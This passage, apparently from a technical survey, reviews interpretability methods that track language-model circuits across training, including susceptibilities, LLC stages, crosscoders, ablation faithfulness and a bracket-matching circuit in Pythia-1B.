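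Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s and therefore similar susceptibilities. In the example, capitalised words after context A and new lines after context B have opposite weights in the second mode. They would fall into separate clusters if the network responded strongly to this mode, but might not if it had not learned the difference. In Pythia-14M, words such as "However" after a full stop form separate clusters from new lines after a full stop.

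Nobody can calculate the modes of real language, because that would require the true probability of every token in every context. The theory therefore explains why clusters are likely to form but cannot predict which ones. It also works best when a few modes account for most of a token's response.

Because the numbers s_αβ(xy) depend only on the data, two networks might produce similar clusters even if they used different algorithms. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar et al., 2026) tests whether susceptibilities can reveal the algorithm itself. It studies 38,019 simple automata that decide whether a string contains an "A" or a "0". All of them classified every test string correctly, but only some kept accepted and rejected strings in separate intermediate states. The paper proves that this separation limits two blocks of the response matrix to rank 2 or lower. In its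 estimates, the low ranks appeared in exactly the automata that kept the strings apart. Susceptibilities can therefore distinguish machines that behave identically on the test strings, at least when each component is a single entry in a small table of rules. This has not been shown for transformers.

### The match with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with SAE features. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs that other researchers had trained on three middle layers of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. For each cluster, they took up to 30 examples and looked for a feature whose activation on the predicted token was at least 0.1 and among the highest tenth in the surrounding text. They counted a feature as a match if it met both conditions in at least 80% of the examples.

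By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Almost all of the matched features met the same test on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters, so they were not just active everywhere. Since SAEs use activations and susceptibilities use changes to the weights, the agreement is evidence that many of the clusters are not artefacts of sampling or clustering.

The comparison does not show that the two methods found the same functional components. A cluster is a group of tokens, and a feature that is active on those tokens may be unrelated to the heads that responded to them. The features also came from a different network. Some agreement is likely even if the methods found different components, because many clusters contain only one next token and SAEs often have features for particular tokens. Each cluster also had nearly 100,000 candidate features, 32,768 in each of three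 layers. The researchers could measure this effect by counting matches for groups of examples that share a next token but come from different clusters.

The 251 unmatched clusters may still be valid. An SAE may divide a broad pattern among several features, none of which is active on 80% of the examples. This could easily happen with the cluster of prepositions, which contains 7,071 tokens. Gordon and colleagues also point out that several features usually describe one token, while their algorithm assigns each token to at most one cluster. Other patterns may appear only in layers they did not examine, or only in the smaller model. Some unmatched clusters may combine unrelated examples, and others may reflect ways of processing text that SAEs miss. Training an SAE on Pythia-14M itself would rule out differences between the models as an explanation. Ablating the heads that respond most strongly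 to an unmatched cluster would show whether predictions on its tokens depend on those heads more than other predictions do.

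## Following known circuits through the stages of training

Wang and colleagues plotted a small model's susceptibilities at four points in training and described the work as embryology. A biologist can often identify a tissue by when it formed and what it grew from, even if its cells look much like those of other tissues. Researchers who apply this idea to networks think a component is best identified by when it appears and which components have to exist first. On this view, an induction head is a head that forms after previous-token heads and uses their output.

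Testing this requires a circuit that researchers already understand, and checkpoints from the period in which it formed.

### The jump in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues found that in their models with more than one layer, most of the improvement in in-context learning (the benefit of having more preceding text) came in one short period early in training. Heads that passed the induction test formed in the same period. Barez and colleagues explain that before then, a model predicts from token frequencies and gains nothing from seeing the same sequence earlier in the text.

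Ablating an induction head in the finished model can show that in-context learning depends on the head, but not that the head's formation produced it. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each position's attention key included some information from the preceding token, which a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is good evidence for the developmental view, because removing the need for an earlier component changed when the later one appeared. However, the new architecture could also have helped other components that use earlier text.

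*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump in a small network that had to copy the right label from earlier in its input. The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, instead of among all five. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. Blocking the first layer's direct effect on the output, but not its effect on the second layer, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

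### Progress measures for grokking

A sudden change in behaviour can hide a gradual change inside the network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that memorised its modular addition examples long before it could answer new ones. They first identified the few wave frequencies that the trained network combines to do the addition. At earlier checkpoints, they then measured the loss when they kept only those frequencies in the output, and the loss on training examples when they removed only those frequencies.

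The first measure began to fall and the second began to rise while accuracy on new examples was still poor. The circuit was already growing, and the network was starting to rely on it even for examples it had memorised. Accuracy on new examples rose later, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues could see this only because they knew which frequencies the finished network used.

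### Stages in the LLC curve

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages of training without choosing a circuit in advance. They trained the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer that later studies of refined LLCs and susceptibilities also used. At each checkpoint they estimated the LLC, which measures how many parameter directions the loss constrains. They smoothed the resulting curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was close to zero.

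| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned or formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (predicting from the current token alone) |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

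The last column comes from separate measurements. For example, the model's predictions were closest to bigram frequencies around step 900. After that, deleting information about token positions began to harm the predictions, as expected if the model had started to use word order.

The loss fell in all five stages, so its direction does not show that anything different happened between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The LLC fell in that period, which suggests that the model became simpler as it improved. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that interaction between heads may be involved.

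When a circuit appears to form also depends on what researchers measure. The heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to use shared parts of the residual stream before step 6,500, when neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. According to Wang and colleagues, this connection strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, whereas the attention pattern of the induction heads changed mostly after step 8,500. The susceptibilities for repeated sequences also began to change slowly around step 2,000, then changed rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. These differences make it harder to identify a component by when it appears, although the order in which the two kinds of head began to work is clearer than the dates.

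The final stage covers two-thirds of the training run, and the loss fell almost twice as much during it as during the third stage. The model was therefore still learning something that the chosen measurements did not capture. Later studies of the same model suggest that this may include changes in the bracket-matching head and the spacing fin, but neither change explains the whole stage.

Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear function from examples in its input. It too went through five stages. In the third and fourth, the LLC fell by 12.3 and 44.1, while the loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05. The model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. The researchers suspect that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall in the LLC, because the output no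 longer depended on many other parameters. Statistics based on the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between stages. The researchers again found no significant change in the fifth stage.

Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages, so the boundaries are probably not accidents of one run. It is less certain that they mark the formation of particular circuits, because the stages are long and so many things can be measured that something would probably change during most stages anyway. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave the question of cause to future work.

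### Two heads that learn to sort

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a model with one layer and two attention heads. The model receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and has to write them in ascending order. To find the next number, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written, and copies it.

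The model learned to sort in roughly the first hundred steps, as the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both measures then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. In the next stage, the heads divided the numbers between them, the loss fell again, and the LLC decreased. The researchers interpret this division as a simpler solution. The heads also divided the numbers without weight decay, although less cleanly, so pressure to shrink the weights cannot be the only cause. But the LLC also fell slightly in a model with one head, where no such division is possible, so the division may not explain the whole decrease.

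When the numbers in the lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head handled a smaller and smaller range of numbers, then stopped copying and began to suppress the numbers that the other head copied. Replacing this head's output with its average raised the loss slightly but did not change the model's accuracy. The head had stopped doing part of the sorting and now made small adjustments to the other head's predictions.

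The order of the training data also affected which circuit a model ended up with. A model whose heads had divided the numbers switched to suppression when the researchers continued training it on the closely spaced lists, but a model that had already developed suppression kept it when they continued training on the original lists. Two models can therefore finish training on the same kind of data with different circuits because of their earlier training. Static analysis could distinguish the two circuits but would not explain why the models differed.

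Urdshals and Urdshals chose the stage boundaries partly by looking at the heads' weight matrices. They note that they would have missed the stage in which the heads overlapped if they had used only the high and low points of their measures, as they say Hoogland and colleagues did.

### Circuits across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in ordinary language models, using all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks were the two-name task, choosing a pronoun to match a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they used a variant of edge attribution patching to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

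Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the two-name task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. Models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the two-name task at about the same rate as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the necessary heads form may limit how quickly models learn. But all Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so the consistent timing could come from the data.

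The heads often changed roles after the circuit had formed, though performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion. The main successor head, which continues ordered sequences such as days of the week, lost its role near the end of training just as another head took it up.

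To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers reverse-engineered the two-name circuit at the end of training and tested its three main steps at earlier checkpoints. They scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating all the heads that could have done the same job. For example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads changed the result by 6 units and ablating every head that could influence the name movers changed it by 10, the score would be 60%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

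The algorithm was therefore more stable than the heads that carried it out. A researcher who treated the name-mover component as a single head would conclude that it had disappeared at 30 billion tokens, even though the model was still moving names. However, the tests began only once every kind of head had appeared, so they do not show how the models handled the task before then. Scores of little more than 50% also mean that other mechanisms could be involved. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the results could differ for more complex tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

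The connections and heads that the search selected also varied. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models, but some changed substantially late in training. The number of parts in a circuit also increased with model size, with correlations from 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks. The 160-million-parameter model did not use the heads that detect duplicate names, while the larger models did.

### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

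In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. They chose 160 facts of ten types and examined the finished model and 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they traced the largest contributions to a prediction backwards through the network. This takes much less computation than activation patching, but the routes it finds are only candidate circuits because the method does not test them by intervention.

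The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens, and on facts about people's names after about 293 billion. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. Hakimi and colleagues sorted these heads by how widely they contributed. General heads contributed throughout the sentence. Each of the others contributed only to naming the subject and answer, to answering one type of question, or to answering a question about one fact.

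From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of general heads kept their category, compared with 72% of heads for one type of question and 48% of single-fact heads. Of the single-fact heads, 29% became inactive and 21% began to serve a whole type of question. Only a fifth of the heads that were in the single-fact category at either the last intermediate checkpoint or the end of training were in it at both. Nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate those two points, which makes the low overlap less surprising.

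These changes may not be handovers like those in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues classified heads by what they do, such as copying a name, while Hakimi and colleagues classified them by where they contribute. A head counted as active in a category if it took part in more than 10% of the relevant predictions, so it could change category by going from 9% to 11% while performing the same operation throughout. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but this does not show that any individual head changed its function.

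All 32 MLPs were active at every checkpoint, and most stayed in the general category. After the model reached 80% accuracy on places, many moved into the category for one type of question. Hakimi and colleagues caution that an MLP contains many neurons, so it may look general and stable even if individual neurons change roles.

### Dating features with crosscoders

Heads are poor units for dating a computation if it can move between them. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders to date concepts across checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and report clear thresholds for when concepts emerge. But autoencoders that researchers train separately on different checkpoints learn different dictionaries, so their features are hard to match. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. If xₜ is the activation vector for the same token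 at checkpoint t, a common version computes

f = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜxₜ + b), x̂ₜ = Dₜf + cₜ.

All checkpoints share the feature strengths f, but each has its own matrix Dₜ for rebuilding its activations. Each feature has a column in every Dₜ, and training penalises the length of that column whenever the feature is active. A feature that does nothing at a checkpoint should therefore have a column of nearly zero length there. Researchers can tell when the feature formed by when its column grows.

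Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, using 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and lasted for most of the remaining checkpoints. Their directions after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular to their directions before it, and rotated more slowly from then on. Features that peaked later tended to be more complex according to a language model's ratings, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

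In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which are active when a token recurs and help predict what followed it before, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues point out that this order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But step 10,000 corresponds to about 21 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many as most Pythia models needed to form induction heads. This may be because a head can copy any repeated token, while the features describe narrower patterns that the model learns to distinguish later. If so, the date when a feature appears does not show when the circuit that produces or uses it formed.

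The choice of checkpoints can also determine which feature histories a dictionary includes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a similar method to the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into scores for each token. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features in the main dictionary peaked early and then faded, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary that left out the checkpoints before step 256. Histories also varied between models, with nearly all features persisting in Pythia-6.9B and most emerging late in OLMo-2-7B.

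In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) dated features by their effect on a task instead of the length of their columns. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints and estimated how much deleting each feature would harm the model's choice of verb form. They then divided the size of each checkpoint's effect by the total across all three. Effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 would give shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the feature matters most at the last checkpoint. The shares don't show whether an effect is helpful or harmful, so a feature that first hindered the task and later helped it would appear to have kept the same role.

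In Pythia-1B, accuracy on these grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Many features that were important at 4 billion tokens were still important at 286 billion, but others mattered at only one of the two checkpoints, even though accuracy hardly changed between them. Early features often responded to particular word fragments, and later ones to broader categories such as prepositions. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, some features for single languages gave way to features shared across languages. The researchers labelled the features by reading examples, which they acknowledge is partly subjective, and estimated most effects from gradients rather than by deleting each feature.

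### What "phase transition" means

Researchers use the term "phase transition" for several kinds of change, which need different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An ability improves quickly | Closely spaced checkpoints, and a jump that does not depend on one choice of score |
| Internal structure changes quickly | A direct measurement of the structure, and an intervention linking it to the ability |
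| A Bayesian learner switches to another solution | The loss and LLC of both solutions, and a switch at about the predicted amount of data |
| A change is discontinuous in an infinitely large system, as in physics | A change that becomes sharper as the system grows |

The jump in in-context learning fits the first meaning, and the changed architecture helps link it to induction heads. In grokking, the ability improves suddenly but the circuit grows gradually, so only the first meaning applies. Bayazit and colleagues use the term for jumps in either accuracy or the similarity of activations between checkpoints. These don't always coincide. In OLMo-1B, for example, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

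Ge and colleagues describe a transition from learning how often tokens occur to learning features. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, so the transition is not a single event. Its timing may also partly reflect the training schedule. *Learning to Read Out* reports that the Pythia unembedding changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. The warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises, ended within that window, at step 1,430. Training the same model with a longer or shorter warm-up would show whether the transition moves with it.

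The third meaning comes from singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner with n examples chooses the solution with the lowest nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ is the LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but an LLC 10 lower. The learner chooses the simpler solution until n reaches about 9,100, where 0.01n = 10 log n, and then switches to the more accurate one. Hoogland and colleagues looked for pauses in the LLC curve because of this theory. They also cite an earlier study of small autoencoders, in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between solutions as the estimated LLC changed. For their own transformers, they did not identify competing solutions or predict when one should replace another, so their stage boundaries are not yet evidence of transitions in this sense.

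## Whether these methods find the circuits that interventions find

Many of the signals described so far change around the time a known circuit forms. But almost everything measurable in a network changes during training, so the shared timing is weak evidence that a signal could be used to find the circuit.

Ji and colleagues use two stricter tests. The signal and the intervention results should agree on which components matter most at one checkpoint, and they should change at the same times across checkpoints. A component's signal should also track that component's importance better than it tracks other components' importance. Otherwise, it could pass the timing test just because everything in the model changes together.

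### Ablation as a yardstick

The interventions used as a standard also vary between studies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers make when they ablate parts of a network, including whether to replace a component's whole output or a single connection, and which value to substitute. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination. Setting an output to zero removes everything the component contributes, while replacing it with an average over similar prompts removes only the part that varies between those prompts.

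The measured effect of removing a component can depend heavily on what replaces its output. When Ji and colleagues set the outputs of all eight first-layer heads in Pythia-1B to zero, the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one fell by half. When they replaced the outputs with the average at each position instead, the preference fell by only 4%.

Backup heads are another problem. In the two-name circuit of GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-mover heads lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores separate these eight from the model's other heads. Scoring each head by the effect of ablating it alone gave an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring each head by how much that effect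 grew after the three main heads were removed gave 0.94, but this requires knowing the main heads in advance.

Gradient and curvature measurements can have the same blind spot, as an example from Ji and colleagues shows. Suppose a network outputs a + b − ab, and that a and b are both 1. The output is 1 and stays there if either weight is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. Slightly changing either weight while the other stays at 1 also has no effect, so each weight's gradient and curvature are zero. Ablating one weight at a time and measuring each weight's curvature would therefore both suggest that each weight is unimportant, and miss that the pair matters.

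Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that seem to step in after an ablation were active all along. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for about half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal values (λ = 1) to the values they would have for the opposite statement (λ = −1). A later component's contribution to the answer followed a nearly straight line,

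E = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for that component. A backup that switched on only when the main neurons failed would produce a bend instead. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they pushed against the main neurons and pushed less as the main signal weakened. The researchers had picked the 81 for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not be typical. If many backups work this way, curvature has a better chance of detecting them, because a component that already affects the predictions also affects the loss.

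There may also be more than one correct circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, extracted from five Pythia models using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits' connections differed, even when the researchers repeated the search with tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found with rare tokens generally also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A method based on training dynamics that disagrees with one published circuit might agree with another that is equally good.

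### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues carried out the first test of this kind in a pretrained language model, using a task with a known algorithm. The model reads a string such as ( [ ] and has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. A program would do this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears.

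With four types of bracket, the finished model's top prediction is correct 59.5% of the time. When it is wrong, it has usually predicted an opening bracket, which the rules usually also allow. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. To find the circuit, the researchers ablated each component and also restored components one by one to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to assign roles to 26 components:

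1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update the stack.
3. Five later heads read the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.
4. One MLP converts that type into the matching closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

As a test, the researchers removed the 24 directions in which the second group writes the contents of the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed at or above 58.4% when they removed sets of 24 random directions instead. They found the circuit without using gradients or curvature, so it could serve as an independent check on methods that use either.

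Some parts of the circuit reduce accuracy. Removing the answer-related output of any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The researchers therefore measured a component's importance by how much its ablation changed the predictions, for better or worse.

### Why curvature and ablation should be related

If the inputs are fixed, the model's predictions depend only on its weights, a relationship Ji and colleagues call the response map. They changed the weights of one component at a time and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new predictions. They call the sum of the diagonal entries of a component's Fisher matrix its Fisher trace. Half of this trace gives the average divergence caused by a small random change to the component's weights.

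Any change to these weights affects the predictions only through the component's output o. Let S be a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in that output. Then, averaged over inputs,

Fisher trace = ½ Σᵢ (∂o/∂uᵢ)ᵀ S (∂o/∂uᵢ),

effect of shrinking the output by a fraction g ≈ ½g² oᵀSo.

Both formulas contain S, so both quantities rise if later layers come to depend more on this output. They differ because the Fisher trace adds up the effects of every change the weights could make to the output, whereas ablation removes only the output the component actually produces.

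### Agreement at the final checkpoint

Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each component in the finished model, using samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve its predictions. The rank correlation between these estimates and the effects of ablation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs, so the agreement does not come only from a difference between the two kinds of component. However, the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The result is therefore evidence that curvature in general is related to the effects of ablation, but not that singular learning theory adds anything beyond curvature.

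On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and it was slightly negative among the heads. Shrinking each output by only 1% instead of removing it gave a correlation of 0.19, so the severity of ablation does not explain the disagreement. The researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text, and that sample contained only 177 closing brackets, versus 5,493 in the artificial strings.

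The choice of units mattered about as much as the choice of text. The main analysis scaled the changes to each weight matrix by the typical size of its weights. When the researchers instead applied changes of the same absolute size to every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also altered the overall size of the changes, so the effects of units and overall size are hard to separate. Either way, a ranking of components by curvature depends on how the researchers scale the changes, and nothing in the network determines which scaling to use.

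### Agreement during training

The researchers measured the Fisher matrix and the effect of ablation for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They correlated the two after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.15 for the values and 0.51 for the changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation between changes was positive for 97% of components, and a smaller test on new strings gave similar results.

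Most of this association is a trend across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that curvature changes when a component's role changes. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components, the correlation was 0.50. Some of the association is specific to individual components, since pairing each component with a random other one gave a correlation of only 0.26.

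This is partly because a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models in which the component, the layers before it and the layers after it came from different checkpoints. They attributed 44% of the changes in the trace to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and 21% to the component's own weights. A component's Fisher trace may therefore rise because other parts of the network have changed.

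They also tested two more specific measures. The gain Fisher measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly. The other measure, which is closer to the original idea of the LLC, roughly counts the directions whose curvature is above a low threshold, without giving steeper ones more weight. The correlations between changes in each measure and changes in the effect of ablation were as follows.

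| Measure | Same component | Median of all components | Same component, circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The gain Fisher easily passes the specificity test. With the gain Fisher controlled for, the Fisher trace added almost nothing (0.07). But shrinking an output slightly is the first step towards setting it to zero, so the gain Fisher is close to a very small ablation. Its success shows that small and complete ablations mostly agree, but is weaker evidence on whether a signal from learning can find the same components independently.

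The count of constrained directions works fairly well for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but fails for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components becoming more important along directions the loss already constrains. Suppose a weight θ equals 1 and changing it alone alters the predictions by ½s²(θ − 1)². If s grows from 1 to 3, the effect of setting the weight to zero rises from 0.5 to 4.5, but the number of constrained directions is still one. The count also depends on the choice of threshold, because the curvatures have no clear gap between constrained and free directions. Lowering the threshold tenfold made the count about four times as large over much of the range.

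### Heads that can replace one another

Measuring components one at a time can miss their joint effect, as it did for the eight first-layer heads. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, from 3.55, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the preference was almost the same, at 3.54, but the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33, so the heads had become much less able to compensate for one another's removal.

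Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). Curvature therefore matched the kind of ablation that misses the redundancy. The researchers also developed a measure of how the response to one component depends on another. It correlated with the interactions found by joint ablation at about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for other pairs. The difference is real but too small to identify which heads back each other up.

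### Samples that leave the neighbourhood

Researchers usually estimate LLCs and susceptibilities with SGLD, whose samples can drift too far from the checkpoint. If the pull back to the checkpoint is weak, the noise alone moves a typical weight by √(ηs) after s steps of size η. For η = 0.00001 and 160 steps, this is 0.04, which is larger than the magnitude of most weights in Pythia-1B.

Ji and colleagues ran the sampler with the software's standard settings on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. The sampled weights typically ended up away from their trained values by about three times the size of a typical weight. The predictions changed by a divergence of 1.56, while the researchers' limit for counting them as preserved was 0.02. None of the 48 runs ended inside the permitted region. A true LLC cannot be negative, but most of the estimates were, because the sampler had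 found weights with a lower loss on the test strings than the checkpoint.

Keeping the weights close enough required a pull of about γ = 700,000, compared with the standard 100. A pull that strong left the loss with almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing small random changes directly, discarding any that left the permitted region and counting those with lower divergence more heavily.

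The studies of the larger Pythia models by Gordon and Urdshals used γ = 300, which by itself would let each weight spread by about 1/√300 ≈ 0.058, roughly twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B's heads. This may be less of a problem in smaller models with larger weights. The results can still be meaningful, because a response to large random changes can reveal structure. In Pythia-1B, SGLD estimates that had left the region still followed how well a probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did. But the estimates' changes between neighbouring checkpoints did not match changes in the probe's performance (0.02), so the estimates would be a poor guide to exactly when that information appeared.

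### The evidence for each approach

Researchers have checked the other approaches against very different standards.

| Approach | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta Discovery from Gradients | People reading the examples | Most clusters had a single next token |
| Gradient Atoms | Moving the weights | Some behaviours changed, but no component was located |
| L3D | Toy networks with known mechanisms | Recovered most of the mechanisms |
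| Spectral edge | Heads and SAE features | Matched neither |
| POLCA | Labels for carrying in addition | Found the examples, not the weights |
| Refined LLC | Known heads and interventions | Separated types of head and pointed to a circuit |
| Mechanistic Data Attribution | Known heads and retraining | Retraining changed when the heads formed |
| Susceptibilities | Known heads and SAE features | Separated induction heads; 50.8% of clusters had an SAE match |
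| Fisher trace | A 26-component circuit | Mostly followed a model-wide trend |

The most encouraging results come from toy networks and a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, where researchers already knew much about the circuits. Mechanistic Data Attribution worked in larger models, but it starts from heads that static analysis has already found. The bracket study is the only one in the table that compares a learning-based signal with a separately identified, complete circuit in a model with a billion parameters. It covers one model and one artificial task, so its result may not hold for other circuits.

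### Skills spread across many weights

All these comparisons assume that the network has distinct parts to find. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this by trying to remove one skill while keeping another. They trained small networks on strings of bits. Some bits in each string specified which of the others to use, and the network had to compute whether the selected bits contained an odd number of ones. The task included two complex skills, each built from its own three simpler skills.

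The researchers removed as many of the neurons that mattered least for the first complex skill as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on it after brief retraining. If the two skills used separate neurons, the second should have disappeared. In many networks they could still recover part of it, and some neurons mattered for both skills. The overlap varied widely between random seeds, and in some networks the second skill did disappear.

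They then tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, to a smaller model for Python code. They scored each neuron and each dimension of the residual stream by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the loss on Python files. Removing the parts with the lowest scores did less damage than removing random parts, but retraining on Python eventually removed the difference. Both versions returned to the original model's loss of about 1.30 after some 5,400 steps of retraining, even with half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions gone.

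This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that this score can find. The evidence is limited because retraining may have rebuilt the skill in whatever parts remained. The score also correlated only weakly with the real effect of removing a residual dimension (0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons). Python is also a broad subject, and predicting it probably requires many computations that the model uses for other text.

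The overlap is a serious problem for methods that assign each head or neuron to a single group, because they will produce tidy groups even if the network has none. L3D and parameter decomposition are less affected because their components can share neurons, but they still assume that a network's behaviour comes from many separate computations. Michaud and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's general abilities come from a single unified algorithm, in which case there may be no specialised circuits to recover.

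Training can also change how separable the skills are. When the researchers continued training the small networks on the first skill with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, they could no longer recover the second skill after pruning. Networks like these, with different amounts of overlap between skills, would be a good test for grouping methods, because a reliable method should find separate components where pruning can separate the skills and shared components where it cannot.

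## What earlier checkpoints add to the last one, and what they cost

Skills that share weights are hard to tell apart in a finished network. Naomi Saphra argues that finished networks can also mislead researchers because some of their structures are left over from learning. In The Gradient, Saphra compares these structures to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function.

Saphra doesn't think ablation fully solves this problem. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may not be responsible for French, but may interact strongly with many other parts of the model. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* calls such interventions "instance-level" because they show only how one trained model handles a given input. Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions and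 that some simple claims about a finished model don't require its training history.

Defenders of static analysis reply that anything that affects a network's behaviour must be present in its final weights. If removing a leftover structure changes that behaviour, the network still uses it, whatever its origin.

### Extra information or easier searching

The training history contains information that the final weights lack about some questions, such as when a component formed or whether different data would have prevented it. It adds no information about the network's present behaviour.

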